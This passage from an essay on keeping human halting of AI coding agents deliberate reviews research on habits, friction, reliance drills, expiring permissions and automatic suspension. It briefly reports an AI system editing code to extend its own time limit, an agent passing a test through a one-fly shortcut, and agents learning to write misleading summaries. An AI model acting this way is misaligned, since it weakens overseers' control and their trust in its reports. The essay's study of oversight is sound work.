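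The first plan is the weakest because it works only if the lead reads the path. Having a plan should make the path easier to notice, but the students in the snack experiments were responding to a single word on a simple screen. A path in the middle of a long command is much easier to miss. If the lead clicks "approve" before reaching it, they won't write a date on the card, and the later plans will fail too.

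The lead also has to want to follow the rule. Sheeran and colleagues found that plans had larger effects among people who were highly motivated to reach their goal. The pilots who thought the limits for a stable approach were too strict would probably have gained little from writing those limits into a plan.

### Watching for the old response

The first plan depends on catching a click before it happens, so the lead might also try to watch for the click. In *Can't Control Yourself?*, Quinn, Pascoe and colleagues (2010) call this vigilant monitoring, which means thinking "don't do it" and looking out for slips.

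Students first kept diaries of the times when they tried not to do something, recording what they were trying to resist and how. Ninety-nine did so for a week and another 33 for two weeks. They later rated their success from 1 to 7. Against strong habits, monitoring themselves averaged 3.83 and leaving the situation 2.81. Against strong temptations, leaving the situation averaged 5.00 and monitoring themselves 3.86.

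Quinn and colleagues conclude that monitoring suits habits, but it scored almost the same against temptations, and both scores were slightly below the middle of the scale. The difference was in leaving the situation, which worked better against temptations, perhaps because people can see a cake but often don't know what sets off a habit. A diary can also include only the impulses that people noticed, so it would miss the slip an overseer most needs to prevent, which is clicking "approve" without realising it.

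An experiment with 65 students tested monitoring more directly. The students practised completing word pairs, such as "knee" with "bend". For some first words, one completion appeared 75% of the time, which built a strong habit. For others, two completions appeared equally often. The students then studied short lists and had to recall the completion from the latest list, even when they had practised the other one more often.

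When the latest list contradicted what they had practiced, students told to be vigilant gave the right word 71% of the time, compared with 64% for those given no instructions and 60% for those told to focus on success. The instruction to be vigilant helped only against the strong habits.

Quinn and colleagues also estimated how much conscious control and habit each contributed. In the model behind their estimates, a person gives the old word when control fails and habit supplies an answer:

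chance of the old word = (1 − C) × H

For strong habits, the chance that conscious control produced the right word (C) was 0.36 without instructions and 0.50 with vigilance. The chance that habit produced the old word if control failed (H) was about 0.63 whatever the instructions. Vigilance therefore cut the overall chance of the old word from about 40% to 32%. Because it didn't weaken the habit, the benefit should disappear when people stop being vigilant.

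It is less certain that the students were noticing a habit as it occurred. The instructions told them to be vigilant while studying the lists and to anticipate which words would be hard to remember, so they may have learned the new words better instead of suppressing the old ones. The students who focused on success also received study advice and gained nothing from it. This suggests that looking for likely mistakes helped the other students, but it could have done so by improving how they studied.

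Habit reversal therapy, a treatment for nail-biting and similar habits, also relies on monitoring. Dill and Holton (2014), in *The Addict in Us all*, say that people learn to notice the habit and then make a different response, and that noticing seems to be the most important part. They contrast this with craving, which people still have to resist after they notice it. Monitoring would therefore probably do little for a lead tempted by a deadline to keep the tool running.

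Monitoring is hard to keep up all day. Quinn and colleagues cite evidence that prolonged effort to hold back a response can worsen mood, keep the forbidden response in mind, and even make it more frequent. Overseers also rarely have anything to catch. If the lead answers forty prompts a day and sees one forbidden edit a month, they must stay alert through about 800 prompts to prevent one slip. The students in the word experiment had to override a practiced response much more often.

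Quinn and colleagues suggest monitoring for a short time while a new response takes hold. The lead could watch closely for the first week or two after making the plans in the table, then rely more on the new response. The old link would remain, though, and Quinn and colleagues warn that it can return.

### Practising the stop

Stopping can become a habit, just as approving can, if the overseer does it each time a particular cue appears. But real breaches are too rare to provide much practice. Under the learning rule used earlier, with α at 0.05, four real stops over two years would raise the strength of the new habit from 0 to only 0.19. Twenty staged stops would raise it to 0.64. Forgetting, which the rule ignores, would probably widen the gap.

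Overseers need to practise stopping the agent in response to the right cue. A lead who stops the agent every evening at six learns to stop it at that time. Likewise, practice at interrupting an agent to steer it may not help much in stopping one that is working well but has just broken a rule. A useful rehearsal would start with a second date on the card and continue until the agent no longer has access.

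When an overseer is tired, a practised stop might be more reliable than a deliberate one. Neal, Wood and Drolet (2013) found that people with low self-control fall back on good habits as well as bad ones. But an overseer who has practised both approving and stopping would still have two competing habits, and would have practised approving far more often.

Sheeran and colleagues found that plans had larger effects when people rehearsed them, which is some direct evidence for rehearsal. But rehearsal can be simple. Adriaanse and colleagues had students repeat the plan in their minds, picture themselves carrying it out, and type it. The lead could easily do that in a few minutes, but it isn't the same as finding the stop control while an agent is deleting files.

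Simulators and emergency exercises let people safely practise the whole act of stopping. But that practice alone may not be enough, since the pilots who landed from unstable approaches mostly felt able to go around but saw less need to. Willingness shown in exercises may also not carry over to real work, as the research on stopping unsafe jobs suggested.

An exercise for overseers should therefore include the reasons they would have for letting the agent continue. The agent should be halfway through useful work that is due that afternoon, perhaps with a colleague waiting for the result. The lead would have to recognise the second breach without a prompt from the trainer and suspend the agent despite those pressures. If the trainer starts the exercise by saying "now stop it", the lead practises only carrying out the stop, which is the easy part.

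In laboratory inhibition training, people respond quickly to most pictures on a screen but hold back when a particular picture or signal appears. They might learn only to associate those cues with not responding, or they might get better at holding back in general. If they learn only the association, an overseer would have to train on realistic approval prompts, because practice with unrelated pictures, such as crisps, wouldn't transfer. To show a general improvement, researchers would have to test people on cues that never appeared in training.

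Even if this training transferred perfectly, it would address only part of the lead's problem. It could help them pause before clicking "approve" or keep them from opening the agent on Friday. But suspending a running agent requires the lead to act, and this training doesn't teach that.

### Planting mistakes to see who catches them

Companies send their staff fake scam emails to see who clicks. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar test for people who use AI. In a reliance drill, an investigator secretly makes an AI tool give worse advice than usual and checks whether the user rejects it. Users fail if they accept advice on a problem they would have solved better alone.

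The investigator can edit the AI's answers by hand or instruct the AI to mislead. In one example, the question describes a patient with an unusual heart sound that points to a hole between the heart's upper chambers. A small OpenAI model usually answers correctly, but when instructed to mislead, it diagnosed a narrowed valve and gave a plausible explanation.

Before a drill, the investigator chooses a mistake that matters but isn't too obvious, and assesses the risk. Afterwards, the investigator repairs any harm and helps people who failed the drill, starting with a simple warning. Hunter and colleagues would never run drills on live systems that control nuclear weapons, and would let some doctors suspend drills during emergencies. They also warn that drills could make staff anxious, too distrustful of good advice, or inclined to use AI tools that nobody monitors.

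Hunter and colleagues outline a trial of drills but report no test of whether they improve anyone's judgement. In the trial, at least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work without AI, a second would use AI, and a third would use AI but also meet one or two planted mistakes and then learn whether they had caught them. The trial would show whether a drill makes students catch more of the AI's ordinary mistakes, and whether it makes them reject good advice.

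Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command was much like a reliance drill, and it shows that these drills can reveal a problem. But each tester received only one such command, so the experiment couldn't show whether failing a drill would have made testers more careful.

Drills could work partly by making it more worthwhile to read prompts. In the earlier example, reading a prompt cost $0.50, caught 80% of dangers and, with one dangerous action in 10,000, saved only $0.16. Suppose the company now turns one prompt in 1,000 into a drill. Reading pays for the lead only if failing the drill would cost them at least:

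($0.50 − $0.16) ÷ (0.8 × 0.001) = $425

The penalty for failing a drill could be embarrassment, a training course or a lost bonus. If one prompt in 100 is a drill, a penalty equivalent to $42.50 is enough. At forty prompts a day, the lead would face a drill every two or three days. Frequent drills with mild penalties could therefore work as well as rare drills with severe ones, and would probably cause less anxiety. But any improvement might come from giving the lead a better reason to pay attention, without weakening the habit of approving.

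Reliance drills, as proposed, test whether users scrutinize the AI's work, because users pass by rejecting a mistake. To test halting, a company would have to stage two harmless edits outside the agent's folder in the same week and see whether the lead suspends the agent. A lead who rejected both edits but kept using the agent would pass the usual drill and fail this one.

### Is a drilled stop still a decision?

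Training the lead to press "stop" as automatically as they once pressed "approve" may seem only to replace one unthinking response with another. An overseer is there to exercise judgement, and a simple program could apply a rule that only requires counting to two.

The usual reply is that the lead exercised judgement when agreeing to the rule. They had time to think, no deadline depended on the answer, and they considered exactly this case. The habit of approving, by contrast, grew out of hundreds of approvals of harmless actions, and the lead never decided to approve edits to another team's files.

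This reply is only as good as the rule. In Henderson and colleagues' experiment, people who planned to switch did so about equally often whether recent results were good or bad. This rigidity helps when good results are a distraction, but hurts when they are a real reason to continue. The experiment also doesn't show which kind of plan led to better decisions, because all three strategies were equally good.

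How much rigidity an overseer should accept depends on how much harm an unnecessary stop could do. For pilots the harm can be serious, because going around has its own dangers. If the lead suspends a coding agent without good reason, the team might lose an afternoon. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a live database could do more damage, so the team would need to plan a safe stopping point for that sort of work.

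The lead can also make the stop automatic and leave the restart to judgement. After a second breach, they would suspend the agent at once and then discuss with a colleague whether the edits were serious. If both edits were trivial, they could restart the agent under the conditions the team had agreed. The agent's good recent work could then count in favour of a restart without delaying the stop.

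A drilled response can also persist after the reasons for it are gone. If the team reorganises its folders, a harmless edit might trigger the stop, and a lead trained to respond quickly might suspend the agent several times before questioning the rule. The team should therefore review the rule on a date set in advance, because if it waits until a second breach, the lead will have an obvious reason to want the rule relaxed.

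## Which changes to the tool and the workplace keep halting a deliberate choice?

Plans, monitoring and rehearsal all need the overseer to do something at the right moment. A company can instead change the tool or the job by removing the cue for a habit, slowing the practised response, or making the tool stop unless somebody acts. Researchers have tested new settings and delays on people, but hardly ever on overseers. The case for expiring permissions and automatic suspension rests mainly on argument.

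Gardner and colleagues distinguish methods that weaken a cue's power to prompt a response from methods that block the response once prompted. Most of the changes below remove the cue or block the response. Neither necessarily erases the learned link between the two, so the habit may return if the company brings back the old screen.

### New surroundings

In *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits*, Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt (2005) studied 115 students transferring to a university in Texas. A month before and a month after the move, the students reported how often and in what circumstances they exercised, read a newspaper and watched television, and what they intended to do.

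Among students with strong exercise habits who felt that little about the circumstances had changed, intentions did not predict how much they exercised at the new university (a slope of −0.16). Among students with strong habits who felt that more had changed, each extra point of intention on a nine-point scale went with about half a standard deviation more exercise (0.51). Students with weak habits acted on their intentions either way (0.27 and 0.30). The move seems to have let students with strong habits act on their intentions again when they felt that more had changed, which is what an overseer would need.

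However, the evidence is patchy. The predicted pattern appeared in seven of 12 analyses, only marginally in one of them, and mostly disappeared when the researchers measured habit by frequency alone. The students also reported their own behaviour, and nobody assigned them to a changed or an unchanged setting.

In the study, different changes disrupted different habits. A new location disrupted exercise, while gaining or losing company disrupted newspaper reading. A new colour scheme may therefore have no effect on a team lead whose cue to approve is the agent pausing and waiting. A redesign could also disrupt habits worth keeping, as the new location did with exercise. For example, a lead who always looks at the file path before approving could stop doing so.

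Moving home seems to create a similar opportunity for change. Verplanken and Roy (2016), in *Empowering interventions to promote sustainable lifestyles*, studied 800 people, half of whom had recently moved. Some received an intervention promoting sustainable behaviour, and eight weeks later it had changed reported behaviour more among the movers. The opportunity seemed to last about three months after a move. Thomas, Poortinga and Sautkina (2016), in *Habit Discontinuity, Self-Activation, and the Diminishing Influence*, used data on 18,053 UK residents. They found that people with stronger environmental views drove to work less, but only if they had moved recently, and the difference faded with time. People choose when and where to move, so some may have picked a home that let them drive less.

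Verplanken and Wood (2006), in *Interventions to Break and Create Consumer Habits*, recommend giving people information when their surroundings are changing anyway. For a company, that would mean explaining the shutdown criterion on the day a team gets a new agent or a redesigned screen, rather than on an annual training day, when everyone's habits would probably be intact.

### Rotation, redesign and days without the tool

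A two-day strike on the London Underground in February 2014 closed 171 of the 270 stations for at least part of the time, forcing some commuters to change their routes. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel records to test whether commuters went back to their old routes. In the 2015 working paper, Larcom and colleagues looked at 6,946 people who had made exactly the same morning journey on all ten working days before the strike. Eight days after the strike ended, the share who had changed route was 1.2 to 5.4 percentage points higher among disrupted commuters than among the rest, depending on how the researchers defined disruption.

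The researchers attribute this to new information. They think a change in habits is an unlikely explanation because two days is too short. The effect was larger where the Underground map distorts distances most, so some commuters had apparently never known that a better route existed. The sample included only people who kept using the Underground every working day, which leaves out anyone who switched to a bicycle for good.

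The closest equivalent for an overseer is a scheduled day without the tool. It would do little to weaken a habit of approving, but it would show the lead how much longer work takes when the tool is stopped. One METR participant thought that a two-hour task might take 20 hours without AI, and a trial could confirm or correct that sort of guess before a breach makes it matter. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends regular unaided work for a different reason, to preserve the skill needed to judge what an agent has done. One day a month would reduce working time with the tool by about 5%. Some people would surely postpone their hardest tasks until the next day, as METR's developers did.

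A new interface takes away more of the familiar cues, but approving can become habitual again. Under the learning rule used earlier, a strong new habit could take anywhere from a day and a half to 12 working weeks to form, depending on whether each approval counts as a repetition or only each day does. That range is too wide to plan by, so a company would have to stage harmless breaches after a redesign and see when refusals start to fall. It should also leave the stop control where it was, so that overseers have to look for "approve" but not for "stop".

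*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes rotating people between tasks, enforcing breaks, and splitting long periods of oversight into shifts. The paper bases these proposals on research into attention and fatigue but doesn't test them. A fresh reviewer should have a weaker habit, but that isn't enough, since five out of six of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command even near the start of a session. Rotation also makes the lead's rule harder to apply, because if one person sees Tuesday's breach and another sees Thursday's, neither will know about both unless they share a record.

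### Friction

A delay or an extra step gives people time to respond deliberately instead of out of habit, as extra time did in the laboratory. The phone app one sec, which Grüning and colleagues tested in 2023, makes people pause when they tap an app they want to use less, then lets them choose whether to open it.

A company could put the same pause in front of the coding agent whenever the agent has breached its limit twice in a week. A lead who had opened the agent on Friday out of habit would probably notice and close it, but one with a deadline would wait out the pause and carry on. The pause would not stop an agent already running.

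Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested friction on people receiving AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times out of four. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others first had to wait 30 seconds, ask to see it, or make their own choice. The table shows what happened when the AI picked the wrong ingredient.

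| | Suggestion shown at once | Extra step first | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI's mistake | 64% | 48% | – |

The three extra steps worked about equally well. They reduced people's reliance on bad advice, but people who never saw the advice still did much better on the questions where it was bad. Over all the questions, people with an extra step were right 57% of the time and people without one 56%, which suggests that the extra thought also led some people to reject good advice. The experiment measured scrutiny and took about 15 minutes, so it can't show whether a 30-second wait would still make people think after six months or whether they would do something else while they waited.

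People don't much like being slowed down. Participants rated the versions with an extra step as more complex. They also tended to like and trust the AI less when they did better at spotting its mistakes, although average liking did not reliably differ between the two kinds of design. In "Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think" (*Communications of the ACM*), the psychologist Giuseppe Riva says that professionals in high-stakes work may tolerate such steps, but that people making routine decisions usually abandon systems that demand effort. An overseer's work is routine but occasionally high-stakes. Many Claude Code users have already turned off some of their prompts, so a company that adds steps people can remove may end up with less oversight than before.

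The time lost to added delays depends on which actions trigger them. A 30-second wait on each of forty prompts a day takes up 20 minutes. The same wait on one out-of-folder edit a month is barely noticeable, and because it is rare, the lead has less chance to get used to it.

The effect of an extra step also depends on which question people have to answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI tool's plan for a writing task. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental load. Asking what would happen if a step changed worked less well, and combining the two questions seemed to add no benefit. In separate interviews, however, people found the what-if question more helpful, so a company that chose its prompts by staff preference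 might well choose the less effective one.

Another option is to vary the help from one decision to the next. In 2026, Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, described a system that learns when to show a full recommendation, when to give only a partial explanation, and when to withhold the answer. In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people choosing exercise prescriptions for fictional patients, people made better decisions with the version trained for accuracy than when they were always given a recommendation with an explanation. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments of the same sizes, in which a version trained to help people learn beat the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only among people who don't particularly enjoy hard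 thinking.

An approval tool could use the same idea to add delays only for risky actions or for users who had begun to answer very fast. But if it misclassified a dangerous command as routine, it would remove the pause that might have helped the lead catch it.

### Prompts that resist a practised click

In the app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues, warnings that kept changing their appearance slowed the decline in refusals but didn't stop it. The students saw about 71 warnings in three weeks. A lead who answers forty prompts a day reaches that number on the second day, so the benefit of changing the warnings' appearance might shrink much sooner for an overseer.

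Moving the buttons could help in a different way. If "deny" is placed where "approve" used to be, a lead who clicks from habit refuses a harmless action and loses a few seconds. If that place is left empty, the click does nothing. Either mistake is less harmful than approving a forbidden edit. The lead will eventually learn the new position, though, and if the buttons move every time, the lead may instead form a habit of looking for the word "approve" and clicking it.

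A prompt can also require a response that depends on what it contains. For an edit outside the project, the lead might have to type the name of the folder the agent would change. This makes the lead read the name, though people can copy a word correctly without considering whether the edit is allowed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests similar checks before consequential actions, along with questions such as what assumption an approval depends on.

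The software around the agent should supply that name, because the agent's own description may be misleading. According to the paper, if developers count approvals as success when they train agents, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

A good display can make a problem easy to see at a glance. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports fieldwork for the research organisation Data & Society in a biology laboratory that tests AI agents. One researcher there checked an agent's analysis of walking flies by plotting the positions of a left and a right leg. The two lines should rise and fall alternately, and if they don't, something went wrong before the analysis started. The lead's equivalent would be a counter of how many times the agent has left its folder this week.

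Such cues reveal only the problems someone designed them to reveal. In the same laboratory, an agent could shift every label by one video frame and the plot would still look plausible. Likewise, the lead's counter would stay at zero if the agent did something harmful inside its own folder.

### Fewer, more serious prompts

If people get used to approving because they see forty prompts a day, an obvious remedy is to ask them less often. A company can let the agent take harmless actions without approval, have software check the rest, and ask people only about decisions that need judgement.

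Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a year, ten of them dangerous, and a lead reviews them all by answering about forty prompts a workday. Now suppose an automated check sends the lead only the actions it flags, which are 89% of the dangerous ones (the rate Anthropic reported) and 2% of the harmless ones (an invented figure). The lead then sees about 209 prompts a year, and about one in 23 is dangerous instead of one in 1,000. Each prompt is much more worth reading, but nearly all are still harmless, so a habit of approving can still form. If every approval counts toward the habit, the learning rule suggests that a strong one would take about 15 weeks to form instead of a day and a half.

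The lead also never sees the dangerous action that the check misses. If the lead approves half of the dangerous actions that the check flags, between five and six of the ten go ahead, whereas only one would if the check blocked everything it flagged. The check should therefore block whatever it flags as dangerous by default, and a person should release the harmless actions it stopped by mistake. People were a poor backup in Anthropic's experiment, where testers blocked only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed.

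Software can also approve work that a specialist would reject. Passi and Singh describe an agent that had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly to stand in for the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the test's limits and passed. Researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

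Overseers also lose practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over. Someone who refuses two actions a year may be slow to recognise the next one that should be refused. Yan's participants saw fewer prompts than the comparison group and blocked less of what they should have blocked, so fewer prompts don't guarantee better attention to each.

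Batch review is a compromise in which the agent finishes a unit of work and the lead then examines all the changes together. Tuesday's and Thursday's edits could appear in one list, which would make the second breach hard to miss. But the agent would already have made both edits, so the lead could only undo them. The record must also be short enough to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about where US presidents were born.

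### Making it cheaper to stop

Once an agent is running, a company should make stopping it easier. Adding friction to approvals doesn't help at that point, because the agent continues without any clicks. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* argues that people avoid emergency stops because restarting is slow and expensive, so they let the process run or find a workaround. The paper proposes a third option, a temporary intervention that pauses or adjusts the system and then lets it resume.

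Its example is a lorry with automatic emergency braking. Cars joining a motorway can set off the brakes unnecessarily, so some drivers switch the system off and sometimes forget to switch it back on. A pause button would turn it back on after a fixed time. If drivers pressed the button at every junction, the manufacturer would know that the system needed changing.

A pause would suit a lead who sees something odd and wants ten minutes to look into it. Pausing is a smaller decision than halting the tool outright, so it is easier to make. The water-company crews who stopped jobs readily also saw stopping as an ordinary part of the work. The paper is conceptual, though, and gives no evidence that people with a pause button stop more often.

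Automatic resumption is wrong for a shutdown criterion. It suits the lorry's brakes because the danger there is that someone forgets to restore them, but when an agent has broken its limits twice, the danger is in letting it run. If the agent restarts by itself after an hour, a lead who is busy elsewhere has overridden the team's rule without deciding to. The default should be whichever state is safer if everybody forgets. The lead's agent can therefore resume by itself after a pause for a first breach, but a suspension after the second should last until someone lifts it.

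### Permission that runs out

An expiring permission applies the same principle to ordinary use. For example, the agent may work until Friday evening and then stop unless someone renews its access. The lead no longer has to interrupt a practised activity to halt the agent, because doing nothing is enough. Of the changes discussed so far, only this one reverses the omission problem, since an overseer who is tired, distracted or reluctant to decide leaves the agent stopped instead of running.

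Renewal can become a habit too. If someone renews every time and α is 0.05, the same learning rule gives a rough estimate of how quickly that happens.

| Renewal | Habit strength after a year | Longest wait before an overlooked breach comes up for review |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 0.93 | 7 days |
| Every month | 0.46 | about 30 days |
| Every three months | 0.19 | about 90 days |

Frequent renewals build the habit they are supposed to prevent. Rare renewals build less of it, and the habit would probably fade further between them, but they leave a misbehaving agent running for longer. A company could reduce this trade-off by making renewal depend on the agent's record. The lead could renew an agent with no breaches in one click, but would otherwise have to list the breaches and say why the agent should continue. The longer form would then appear too rarely to become routine, although a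 lead in a hurry could still paste in last month's reasons.

Permissions that expire can also interrupt work at a bad time. If an agent loses access halfway through moving a database, the team will quickly ask for longer permissions or permanent ones.

### Suspension without a decision

The lead's criterion requires only counting edits outside a folder, which software can do better than a busy person. The system could record Tuesday's edit and withdraw the agent's access as soon as it recorded Thursday's. Habit, fatigue, a deadline or a lost count would not affect that halt. People would still make deliberate choices beforehand, when the team sets the rule, and afterward, when someone decides whether to restart the agent.

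A time limit or a count is a safeguard only if the coding agent can't change or reset it. Passi and Singh describe how the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research and set a time limit on each experiment. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

False alarms can also bring habit back. Suppose the agent edits 300 files a week and the software wrongly counts one edit in 500 as outside the folder. The expected number of false breaches, m, is then 0.6 a week. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least two, and so of a needless suspension, is:

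1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m) ≈ 12%

That is one needless suspension about every eight weeks, which a team could probably tolerate. If the software is wrong about one edit in 100, m is 3 and the chance is 80%. The lead would then restart the agent nearly every week, almost always for good reason, and restarting would become a habit, just as approving had.

Automatic suspension also works only for criteria that software can measure, such as a file path or an amount spent. Software can't reliably detect when an agent has taken an unacceptable scientific shortcut, as the case of the single fly shows. A person still has to notice when an agent breaks a rule of that sort and decide whether to halt it.

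### Someone who doesn't use the tool

That person doesn't have to be the lead. A colleague who doesn't work with the agent every day has had little chance to form a habit of approving its actions, and loses less if the agent stops. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends this kind of separation mainly because someone who benefits from the agent's work has an incentive not to interfere with it.

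The colleague should judge the case before hearing what the lead thinks. Suppose each would wrongly keep the agent running in 40% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in only 16%. If the colleague follows the lead, both will be wrong in 40%, but the lead may feel safer because somebody else has checked.

Oversight by someone distant from the tool has drawbacks. An outsider may not know which settings file matters, and would have struggled to see what was wrong with using one fly. They may also lack the power to act. Passi and Singh say that organisations should specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its credentials or demand a rerun, and should give those people time and training. Without these measures, they warn, overseers may be blamed for failures they had no real chance to prevent.

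Involving a colleague takes the least effort when they decide only about restarts. Software suspends the agent after the second breach, and the colleague, who has no work waiting on it, decides whether it may run again. They might do this a few times a year, too rarely to form a habit. If the agent kept breaching its limits, they would get more practice at restarting it but also more reason to refuse.

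| Method | Best evidence | Setting tested | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New surroundings or interface | Intentions guided strong exercise habits only where students saw more change (0.51 against −0.16) | Students changing university | Disrupts good habits too, and may wear off |
| Days without the tool | 1.2 to 5.4 points more commuters changed route | London Underground strike | Lost output |
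| Rotation and breaks | Proposal | None | Handovers can lose the count of breaches |
| Thinking before seeing advice | 48% followed a wrong suggestion, against 64% | Online food task with a simulated AI | Time and users' dislike |
| Warnings that change appearance | 76% of risky apps refused after three weeks, against 55% | Students installing apps | Refusals still decline |
| Automated checks and fewer prompts | Check blocked 89% of dangerous commands; testers blocked 14% | Paid testers using a coding agent | Nobody sees what the check misses, and people lose practice |
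| Temporary pause | Conceptual argument | None | The tool may resume without a decision |
| Expiring permission | Argument from how habits form | None | Renewal can become routine |
| Automatic suspension | Argument from how habits form | None | False alarms, and criteria that software can't measure |
| Second person outside daily use | Proposal | None | Staff time and less knowledge of the work |
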